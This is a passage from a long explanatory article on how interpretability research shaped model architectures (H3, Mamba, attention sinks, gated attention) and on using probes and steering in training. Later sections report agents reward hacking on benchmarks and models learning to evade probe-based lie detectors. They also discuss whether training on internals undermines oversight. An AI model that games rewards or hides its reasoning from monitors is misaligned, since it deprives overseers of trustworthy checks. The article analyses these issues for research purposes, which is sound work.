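H3 closed most of the gap to the Transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest did even better, with a perplexity of 19.6. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of the same size.

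Interpretability deserves some of the credit for this, but how much depends on the result. Among models without attention, the layer designed around the small tasks beat the older ones by at least three points of perplexity, a large difference. The choice of layer hardly mattered in the hybrids. When Fu and colleagues kept two attention layers and filled the rest of the model with Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tasks, the perplexity was 19.8, so nearly all of the hybrid's lead over the Transformer was achievable without H3. The faster generation comes from the fixed-size summary, which state space models already had. Associative recall was not new either, as Fu and colleagues take the task from a 2016 paper. Interpretability helped by giving them a reason to think this old test mattered for language.

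### What became of H3, Hyena and Based

Several of the same researchers soon produced a successor, Hyena. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes its design tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The researchers made the recall tasks harder, for example by using more distinct tokens, and used the results to work out which properties of attention a replacement needed. Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions, which combine each token with earlier ones using weights that depend on how far back those tokens are. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity on a standard text dataset with 20% less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, it ran about 100 times as fast as a highly optimized version of attention.

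In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models on the same data and found that attention still beat the best convolution-based designs by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

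This was surprising, because H3 and Hyena had passed recall tests almost perfectly. According to Arora and colleagues, the tests were too easy. They usually had one question per text, always in the same position, and used fewer than 50 distinct tokens. Real text requires many acts of recall at unpredictable distances. Hyena's convolutions apply the same weights to every text, so they handle varying distances badly, whereas attention computes which tokens to connect for each text. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version of the task with several questions per text, and it reproduced the gap. The original finding about induction heads may have been sound, but the small task left out an important part of the problem.

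The same group used the harder task to design another architecture, called Based. It applies ordinary attention to a small window of recent tokens, 64 in some versions, and linear attention, an approximation that takes less compute, to the whole text. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues proved that the memory a recurrent model needs for this task grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A model that keeps a small, fixed-size summary therefore has to lose some of the information. At 1.3 billion parameters, Based generated text about 24 times as fast as a Transformer. But on one test of extracting facts from documents, it scored 24%, compared with 73% for the Transformer and 13% for Mamba, another new architecture.

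Mamba is the model from this family that has lasted. Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that they built on intuitions from two small tasks, including the induction head task. A state space model fails these tasks if it updates its summary of earlier tokens the same way for every new token. In Mamba, the current token determines how the summary changes, so the model can keep some tokens and ignore others. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size. Dao had also worked on H3, and Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's.

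Developers now use Mamba layers in large models, usually alongside some attention. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count of 101 language models by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists seven with Mamba or similar recurrent layers, five of them from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The count has no category for H3, Hyena or Based. Another 15 models use DeltaNet or related layers, which also keep a fixed-size summary, but DeltaNet dates from early 2021, before anyone had described induction heads.

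Gu and Dao would probably have built something like Mamba even without research on induction heads. Gu had worked on state space models for years, older recurrent networks already let the input control what they remembered, and the other task Gu and Dao relied on was a variation on an old copying test. Much of Mamba's practical value comes from an algorithm that makes it run fast on GPUs. The induction head task helped show them what earlier state space models lacked, and may have saved them time.

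### Attention sinks and streaming

Research on attention sinks went straight from a finding to a fix, without a small diagnostic task in between. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to handle conversations of any length without filling up their memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, they found that keeping only the most recent tokens in the key-value cache ruins the model as soon as the very first tokens of the text are discarded. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with a cache of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

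Xiao and colleagues found that beyond the model's bottom two layers, nearly every head attended heavily to the start of the text, even though the content of a book's first four tokens rarely matters thousands of words later. When they replaced those tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered rather than their content.

Their explanation comes from the formula for attention. If a head gives token *j* a score of *s*ⱼ, the share of attention that token receives is

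exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ₘ)

where the sum covers all the tokens the head can see. The shares always add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, even when no earlier token is relevant. During training, models learn to put the unneeded attention somewhere harmless. The first tokens are convenient because every later token can see them. Xiao and colleagues call them attention sinks. Discarding them removes a large part of the sum in the formula, so the remaining tokens suddenly receive far more attention than the model learned to expect.

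This fix needs no retraining, and it let several families of models run stably over texts of 4 million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as the only workable alternative, recomputing the recent context for every new token. The method lets a long conversation continue, but the model still can't use anything it has discarded.

Interpretability was nearly necessary for this fix, although an engineer could have noticed that performance collapsed when the first token disappeared, and kept that token without knowing why. The attention patterns and the line-break experiment explained the failure and also suggested changes to training. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with an extra token at the start of every text to serve as a sink, and these models then needed only that one token instead of several. This work did not require a full account of the circuit. More than two years after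 the practical fix, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the sink at the first position to a subnetwork of two blocks.

Another remedy changes the formula by adding a constant to the sum. The shares can then add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to very little. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, released in 2025, use a version in which each head learns the size of the extra term. Xiangming Gu, who studies attention sinks at Google DeepMind and the National University of Singapore, names GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as models whose designs take sinks into account. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, also by Raschka, lists a coding model with learned attention sinks that the company Recursive released in October 2026. Learned sinks are probably the most direct case of a finding about model internals becoming a standard component, because their purpose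 is to give heads what the finding showed they lacked, a way to attend to very little.

### Gated attention

Qwen3-Next deals with sinks differently, by adding a gate to attention. The design comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team. If *A* is the output of attention and *X* the input to the layer, the gated output is

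*Y* = (*A* ⊙ σ(*XW*_g)) *W*_o

*W*_g and *W*_o are matrices of learned weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A gate value near 0 blocks the corresponding part of the output, and a value near 1 lets it through. The model can therefore discard a head's output when it contains nothing useful.

Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants, with gates in five positions. Their main comparison used a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. With the best gate, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 58.79 to 60.82. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement, since using them for more attention heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953, while a much smaller gate, with one value per head, lowered it to 5.792. The gates slowed the model by less than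 2%.

Gates also made training more stable. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed to train at a high learning rate without the gate. With the gate, it trained successfully and outperformed the ungated model trained at a lower rate. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

It would be natural to conclude that the gate works because it removes the attention sink, but the order of events is against this. Qiu and colleagues had noticed that gates in earlier architectures seemed to help by themselves, so they tried many versions and kept the best. They looked at attention sinks afterwards, when they wanted to know why it worked. Their own measurements also show that a gate can improve the model while leaving much of the sink in place:

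| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Best gate, after attention | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Same gate, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate applied to the values before attention mixes them | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Best gate, with values limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The shared gate provides 85% of the improvement in perplexity while leaving nearly two-thirds of the sink, and the limited gate provides nearly half while leaving almost all of it. Removing the sink therefore can't account for most of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the nonlinearity that the gate adds. Without a gate, attention applies two linear operations in a row, which are equivalent to a single, less expressive one. Anything nonlinear between them should help, and normalizing each head's output at that point lowered perplexity to 5.847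 with almost no extra parameters.

Attention sinks may matter more for long texts. After the researchers extended their models' context length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-context benchmark at the full length, and the ungated model scored 31.65. They suggest that ungated models depend on sinks, which adapt badly to the extension, but they offer no rigorous theory.

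Interpretability helped explain this gain but did not cause it, judging by whether engineers would have built the component anyway. However, an analysis of model internals had led to this kind of gate two years earlier, for a different purpose. Qiu and colleagues describe that work, a 2023 paper on "quantizable" Transformers, as the closest to theirs. In it, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues studied why some activations become extremely large, which makes it hard to store a model's numbers in a more compact, less precise form. They traced the problem to attention heads learning to do nothing, and added a similar gate to make this easier. The Qwen team's contribution was to show, by comparing variants, that the gate improves large language models.

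Developers adopted gated attention quickly. According to Alibaba Cloud, the selection committee at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, expected wide adoption because the change is easy to make and the evidence for it is extensive. Raschka's guide *Gated attention* describes its use in every fourth layer of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, and in every layer of Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives better comprehension of context as the reason for using it. Of the 23 models that the *LLM Architecture Gallery* dates to October and November 2026, 13 use some form of gated attention. They include Tencent's Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters), and a Meta model with 816 billion parameters. A few of the 13 inherited the gate from an earlier model, so not all of them reflect an independent decision to use it.

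In Qwen3-Next, the savings in compute and memory come from the DeltaNet layers, which make up three-quarters of the model. Raschka points out that the gate in the remaining attention layers leaves the key-value cache the same size, and that compute in those layers still grows with the square of the text's length.

### Early exit and register tokens

The logit lens is a simple interpretability tool that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the model's output step to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Often the right answer appears well before the last layer. This suggests that a model could save computation by skipping the remaining layers once its prediction has settled, a technique called early exit.

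Engineers were building image classifiers with early exits by 2016 and had tried the method on Transformers before the logit lens appeared, so the idea did not come from interpretability. In 2023, Alexander Yom Din and colleagues used an improved version of the lens to decide when GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, could skip their remaining layers. The models skipped a few percent more layers than with an existing method, at similar accuracy. The lens was at most a helpful addition, making early exit easier to understand and slightly better.

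Register tokens are a stronger example of interpretability research improving an architecture. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues studied vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In some of these models, a few patches of plain background had unusually large activations. The models seemed to be using these patches to store and process information about the whole image, which degraded the information about the patches themselves. The researchers added several blank tokens, called registers, to serve this purpose instead. The unusual activations disappeared from the patches, and the models did somewhat better at tasks that depend on local detail, such as outlining objects. Meta has released versions of its DINOv2 image models with registers. Others had added spare tokens to Transformers before, but without this finding there was no particular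 reason to expect them to fix this problem, so the interpretability work was probably necessary.

### Whether any of these gains lasted

The H3 paper alarmed some safety researchers because it seemed to confirm that interpretability research could speed up capabilities. Others replied online that no such advance had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or held up at larger scale. They cited the Bitter Lesson, computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat systems that rely on built-in human knowledge. On this view, scaling would make a layer designed to imitate an induction head unnecessary.

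Potts took the opposite position in August 2025. His examples of improvements that came from interpretability include H3, Based, register tokens and the many changes that followed from studying attention sinks. He also cites Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2013 found a better image classifier with the help of a method for visualizing what a classifier responds to. In reply to the Bitter Lesson, he argues that an improvement based on interpretability does not have to build in human knowledge. Researchers who studied how Transformers represent a token's position found better ways to encode it. These helped make today's long context windows possible, and just scaling up the old method would not have been enough.

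H3 and Based are weak evidence of lasting gains, since developers adopted neither, although H3 contributed to the design of Mamba. The work on attention sinks and position encodings has lasted, but Potts counts it as interpretability under a broad definition that includes informal analysis by engineers trying to fix a problem. Fewer of these examples meet Barez and colleagues' stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires intervention. The attention sink study arguably does, because Xiao and colleagues inspected the attention patterns and then tested their explanation by replacing the first tokens.

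The skeptics' general claim no longer holds, although they were right about H3 itself. Mamba layers, whose designers drew on the induction head task, are in Nvidia's largest Nemotron models, and learned sinks are in models from OpenAI. Gated attention is still used at 2.8 trillion parameters, though it is the hardest of the three to credit to interpretability. The changes that lasted also tend to be small and general, such as an extra term in a formula, which fits the Bitter Lesson better than a layer built to reproduce one particular mechanism.

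One participant in those discussions also warned that if only a few advances inspired by interpretability survive, a long run of failures is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect. None of the gains so far has been that large. The best gate lowered perplexity by about 4%, and the streaming fix made one way of running models much faster without making the models more capable.

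## Using internal signals to steer and train models

Developers can also use internal signals on an existing model without redesigning its architecture. The least invasive method is steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can also use the signals in training, by choosing data according to the internal features it activates, rewarding the model for a good score from a probe, or trying to control what the model learns from each example. The more training relies on a signal, the more lasting its effect on the model, and the harder it is to use that signal afterwards as independent evidence about how the model behaves.

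### Steering at run time

To steer a model, researchers first need a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation they want to change. A common way to get one is to run the model on texts that involve some concept and on similar texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = *h̄*₊ − *h̄*₋

At a chosen layer, they then replace the activation *h* with

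*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

and let the model continue. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the model away from the concept. Setting *α* to zero restores the original model, so steering is easy to undo.

Finding a good value of *α* takes trial and error. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam discusses an old demo in which too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish. He explains that models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle, so a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts through the middle, where there is no day, and gives the steered model an activation unlike any it normally produces. Steering along the curve works much better, and Goodfire has used this to control properties as specific as the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein.

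Researchers also use steering to study and improve reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews work on models trained to reason at length before answering. Several studies found directions for behaviors such as reflecting on an answer or backtracking from a mistake. Some of these directions already exist before the reasoning training, which suggests the training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. In one study, training a very small number of extra parameters brought out reasoning in a base model. If this holds widely, interpretability could help developers get some of the benefits of reasoning training at much lower cost.

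The same research shows that this control is limited. Steering works best after the model has finished setting out the problem, and steering too hard can make the model return to its original behavior. The research is also useful to overseers, because probes on certain layers can detect whether the model's answer is correct, and this information is closely related to whether the model pauses to reflect.

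Some gains from working on internals have nothing to do with safety. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports about 30% more viable candidate materials from a diffusion model after the company gave it feedback from the model's own internals. Another Goodfire project separated the weights a model uses to memorize facts from those it uses for general reasoning. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the model did better on some reasoning tasks after the researchers removed the memorization weights. The removal also made factual recall worse, so it isn't a gain in general capability.

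### What researchers use these methods for

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, sort more than 200 papers in mechanistic interpretability by whether they can improve a model's alignment, capability or efficiency. In their table, "vector arithmetic" means methods like the steering formula above, and "no intervention" means that the researchers only analyzed or monitored the model. The table's 233 entries divide as follows:

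| Aim | Category | Entries | Vector arithmetic | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Safety and reliability | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Alignment | Fairness and bias | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Alignment | Persona and role | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Capability | Multilingual ability | 21 | 10 | 2 |
| Capability | Knowledge management | 41 | 4 | 6 |
| Capability | Logic and reasoning | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| Efficiency | Training | 27 | 1 | 16 |
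| Efficiency | Inference | 38 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | | 233 | 58 | 52 |

Alignment accounts for 69 entries (30%), capability for 99 (42%) and efficiency for 65 (28%). If efficiency counts as general capability, about 70% of the entries concern capability. For steering by vector arithmetic, however, 32 of the 58 entries are under alignment and only one is under efficiency.

The count is weak evidence of how much the field as a whole contributes to each side. Zhang and colleagues were looking for practical uses, and they found the papers by searching for terms such as "sparse autoencoder", "neuron" and "circuit". They list each paper under an application, regardless of its purpose. For example, the paper on induction heads appears under efficient training, although its aim was safety. More than half of the entries in that category involve no intervention, and excluding all entries without one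 raises alignment's share to 35%. Some categories also mix purposes, because editing what a model knows can mean correcting an outdated fact or removing dangerous information. Most importantly, the count gives every paper the same weight, whether every developer uses its method or none does.

Most of the efficiency work is less ambitious than the word "mechanistic" suggests. In 28 of the 38 entries on inference, the main method is to measure the size of some internal quantity, which helps engineers decide what they can safely drop or compress. For example, storing a model's numbers with fewer bits saves memory but introduces errors, which matter more in some layers than in others. Several methods find the sensitive layers and store those more precisely. In multilingual models, researchers have located neurons and subnetworks that mainly serve one language, so that the model can run only the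 parts it needs for a task.

The table does not include the size of any gain, and gains would be hard to compare across papers because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the field has no standard way to test whether a method has found the right components. Side effects are also common. In one study they cite, changing a very small number of neurons considerably damaged a model's command of language. They propose pairing every measured improvement with a test for harm elsewhere. For instance, researchers who make a model refuse more dangerous requests should also measure how often it refuses harmless ones, and those who improve its mathematical reasoning should test its general knowledge and safety.

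### Choosing training data by its internal effects

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs. To make a lasting change, developers can alter the training data instead, using the model's internals to work out what each example is likely to teach.

This is especially useful in preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for people to read, and their combined effect is hard to predict. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had investigated the training of Olmo 3, a model whose data, training recipes and intermediate versions are all public. Goodfire's method, predictive data debugging, predicts which behaviors a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress before a full training run.

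Preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the other answer discouraged it. Goodfire then tested changes to the data meant to restore the refusals while keeping the capability gains.

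The method also found changes that no one would have thought to test for. For example, training had made Olmo more likely to comply with requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. This change is harmless, but a dangerous one could be just as unexpected, and finding it in the data before training would improve oversight. The method can also aid capabilities, since a developer who can remove a dataset's bad effects can keep more of its good ones. Goodfire's *Large Language Models* advertises a similar service to companies, using probes to identify undesired side effects of training so that developers can filter the data responsible.

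Probes can also help developers choose which tasks a model trains on. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for succeeding at tasks, but it sometimes collects the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three common benchmarks for AI agents. The paper defines reward hacking broadly, to include copying a remembered solution as well as reasoning about hidden tests. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking from simple made-up code examples, subtracting averages as in steering. Their probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

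Developers could use such a probe to pause a training run, find broken or impossible tasks, and repair them before continuing. The probe's score would never be part of the reward. In September 2026 Goodfire was still studying how much this reduces reward hacking. However, choosing data can have nearly the same effect as rewarding a score. If developers threw away every attempt the probe flagged, the model would learn only from attempts with low scores.

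### Rewarding a model through a probe

A reward is easy to compute when a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming. Rewarding a model for getting facts right in a long essay is much harder, because someone has to look up each claim. In the hallucination experiment described earlier, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to avoid most of this work.

The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the factual claims and checked them by searching the web. They used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates whether each claim is false.

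When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks Gemma to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgments, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is their score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma provides by reading the text. To stop the model from always choosing the easier option, the researchers adjusted the reward so that the model made about three corrections for every two retractions.

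Throughout training, the reward probes are applied to a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained generates text, the frozen copy processes that text, and the probes score the copy's activations. Training therefore does not change the model that the probes are applied to.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimate that using Gemini to check the facts instead would have cost about $344,000, or roughly 90 times as much.

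Most of the 58% reduction in hallucinations came from corrections rather than from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. Inserting corrections and retractions as the model wrote its answer made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 points. Repairing the flagged claims accounted for another 13. These results also required generating 32 versions of each repair and using the probes to pick one. With no new training, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by about 31% when the same probes flagged its claims and it inserted its own corrections. Monitoring alone could therefore achieve more than half of the total reduction, although Goodfire credits the whole 58% to training with probe rewards in its marketing.

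Even the full system left many errors. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had improved its score in some undesirable way. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before training (63.4 versus 63.6), so it hadn't become evasive. In a blind comparison of a thousand pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, close to a tie. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and measured the final hallucination rate, so any systematic mistakes in its fact-checking would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

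On ten ordinary benchmarks, the trained model scored higher on four, lower on four and the same on two. Most differences were below one point, and the largest was a two-point drop on MMLU.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
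| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.4 | 55.2 |

These scores suggest that the training neither raised Gemma's general capabilities nor lowered them much. The evidence is weaker for mathematics and reasoning because the researchers' tests did not bring out the model's full ability. Google reports a MATH score of 83.8 for the same model before this training, far above the researchers' 23.3.

Whether this counts as safety research depends on the part of the system one considers. Retracting unsupported claims makes a model better calibrated, which is the kind of improvement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, but replacing false claims with true ones makes it more accurate, which they class as capability. The method itself may matter more than either effect, because developers lack an easily computed reward for many qualities that customers want. Prasad and colleagues suggest using their method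 to make models less agreeable and model-written code less wordy.

The probes also beat a simple black-box alternative. When choosing among up to 256 versions of each repair, the system did nearly 15 percentage points better using the probes than using Gemma's ratings of its own repairs from 1 to 10. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from Gemini's web searches, while Gemma received only an instruction.

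### When a good detector makes a bad reward

Training a model on a probe's score does not always work. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on an arithmetic game in which a program can check every answer. After 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, a probe could tell correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, up from 91.2% before. It was nearly as good as the checking program at picking out correct solutions. But when they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. They found the same problem in a model three times the size. A probe's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a model trains on its score.

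Results with lie detectors are also mixed. Cundy and Gleave got honest models under some training settings and evasive ones under others. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic programming environment and also found that the outcome depended on the training settings. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of this research, reports that strong enough penalties produced honest models that solved as many problems as models with no incentive to cheat. It also describes *Steering RL Training*, an experiment in which penalizing a small model according to a probe eliminated reward hacking in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

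The review suggests that the results vary because some tasks offer the model an easy honest option. A model that doesn't know a fact can say so, so the hallucination experiment may have been a favorable case. A task that a model can hardly complete without cheating would be a much harder test.

### Choosing what each example teaches

A probe reward lets developers choose which answers to encourage, but the training algorithm still determines what the model learns from them. Goodfire hopes to control that as well. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026, around the time the company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

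McGrath describes current training as guesswork, in which developers choose the data, train the model, test it, adjust the data and start again. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared AI to a bus that people can't stop but can try to steer. McGrath adds that the driver is looking into a fogged-up rear-view mirror and turns the wheel only once every few hours. His alternative, *intentional design*, is to observe what a model is about to learn from each example and keep only the lessons that developers want.

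His example is a text in which a model solves simple mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. If developers train a model on many such texts, it gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time, and they may want only the improvement in mathematics.

Training works by computing a gradient, which indicates how small changes inside the model would affect its error on the text. To see what the gradient contains, Goodfire compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If *a*ⱼₜ is the activation of feature *j* at token *t*, *f*ⱼ is the direction of that feature and *g*ₜ is the gradient at that token, the score for the feature over a text of *T* tokens is

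*s*ⱼ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ⱼₜ (*f*ⱼ · *g*ₜ)

The dot product measures how closely the gradient aligns with the feature. Weighting it by *a*ⱼₜ makes tokens count more where the feature is more active. The larger a feature's score, the more the text would affect it. Since the features have labels in ordinary language, a person can read the result as a list of what the text would teach. The list for the pirate text includes mathematics and pirate speech, but also an encouraging tone and sentences that open with "So", which no one had meant to teach.

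McGrath says that deleting the part of the gradient that points towards pirate speech fails, because the data still rewards talking like a pirate and the model finds another way to learn it. He concludes that developers should avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient) and look for ways to make the lesson they want the easiest one to learn. He names several existing algorithms for this that influenced Goodfire, including concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing. With one of them, a person could say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and the system would find the relevant features and block that lesson while keeping the mathematics.

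McGrath admits that this is a toy example with easier solutions, such as rewriting the mathematics without the pirate speech, but his approach would need no new data and would work on each example during training. For alignment, he imagines a language model using a written set of principles to review every update and select what the trained model should learn from it. This could help with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

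The same approach could also make models more capable by letting them learn more from each example. An expert's comment contains far more information than a single reward, and intentional design could direct that information to the relevant parts of the model. McGrath expects a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same increase in computing power. He presents better alignment and faster learning as two results of one method. If he is right, anyone who develops the method for oversight will also advance capabilities.

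There is little evidence so far. Goodfire presents the hallucination experiment as its first demonstration of intentional design, but the experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning and didn't decompose gradients, so it doesn't show that the pirate method works. McGrath says that current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviors, and calls the gradient analysis in his example somewhat hacky. On The Cognitive Revolution, he and Balsam acknowledged that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

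### Keeping interpretability as an independent check

Machine learning researchers keep a test set separate from the training data, because a model's score on examples it trained on is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei discussed using interpretability as a test set for alignment. Developers would train a model to behave well by other means, then examine its internals to see whether the training had worked. The examination is good evidence only if the developers haven't already used it to shape the model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) raises the general concern that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target.

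Some writers therefore reject any use of interpretability in training. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output and use every other signal only to find out what the model is doing.

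After critics used this phrase against Goodfire in February 2026, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that the technique might help a great deal with safety and that people can't know without studying it, though he doesn't claim that companies should train their best models this way. Some goals are much easier to describe in terms of a model's internals than its behavior, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons and not just because it detects that it's being watched. He also thinks that critics apply a double standard. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to accept measures based on behavior but forbid those based on internals.

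Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains than about using a fixed one, because after training with a fixed probe, researchers can probably fit a new probe that works. He also guesses that using a model's internals purely to improve capabilities would damage audits less than using them to make the model safe. Teaching a model to write tidier code is unlikely to affect a lie detector, but teaching it not to deceive might. If he is right, a method can worsen the balance between safety and capabilities without harming oversight, and the uses aimed most directly at safety may need the most care.

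Finally, he argues that interpretability is not yet reliable enough to serve as a test set. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards as experimental. This weakens the case for protecting today's tools regardless of the tradeoffs, but not the case for protecting better ones later. Overseers will most need a reliable check when models are more capable, and by then developers may already rely on the same signals in training.

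Several commenters disagreed with Nanda. One argued that developers who train on a model's behavior can still check its written reasoning and then its activations, but if they train on its activations and the bad behavior disappears, they have nothing further to check. The same commenter expected AI companies to adopt any technique that seems useful unless somebody has already proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place.

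Nanda replied that interpretability includes several tools, so if a simple probe fails, a more complex probe or an activation oracle might still work. This answers the objection only if the tools fail independently, which researchers have hardly measured. He also thought that showing harm would be easy, and said he would probably assign the project to a student.

They also disagreed about how soon companies might do this. Nanda thought companies would need a large benefit to justify the trouble of changing the software that trains frontier models. Another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. Others suspected that Goodfire planned to sell the technique to leading AI companies. Nanda doubted it, partly because those companies could develop the method themselves. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*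 reports that OpenAI has since considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Investigating those breaches is a form of oversight, but if OpenAI bought Goodfire, it could use the same tools in training.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, defends a narrower version of the idea in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are entirely right about language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought. But he believes human brains already do something similar. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to a belief, which is an internal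 state.

Byrnes thinks this works because brains store beliefs and desires separately and update them differently. Rewards change what a person wants, while beliefs change mostly to fit the evidence, so the reward doesn't directly alter the beliefs that trigger it. A language model has no such division, since the same training can change all of its weights. On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction conceding that the separation removes only the most direct pressure on the detector and that indirect pressure remains. He still considers the approach worth studying. One commenter suggested applying rewards only to the parts of a network responsible for its desires, but noted that such parts may not exist.

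Goodfire's frozen copy provides a partial separation of this kind, because the reward never changes the activations that the probes read. Prasad and colleagues found that the probes chose repairs just as well when they read the trained model's activations. They call this encouraging but only "a first data point". The test covered 360 steps of training on one fairly small model, and its results on hallucination may not extend to deception. It also examined the probes that Goodfire had used in training, while an auditor would want results for the ones it had held back.

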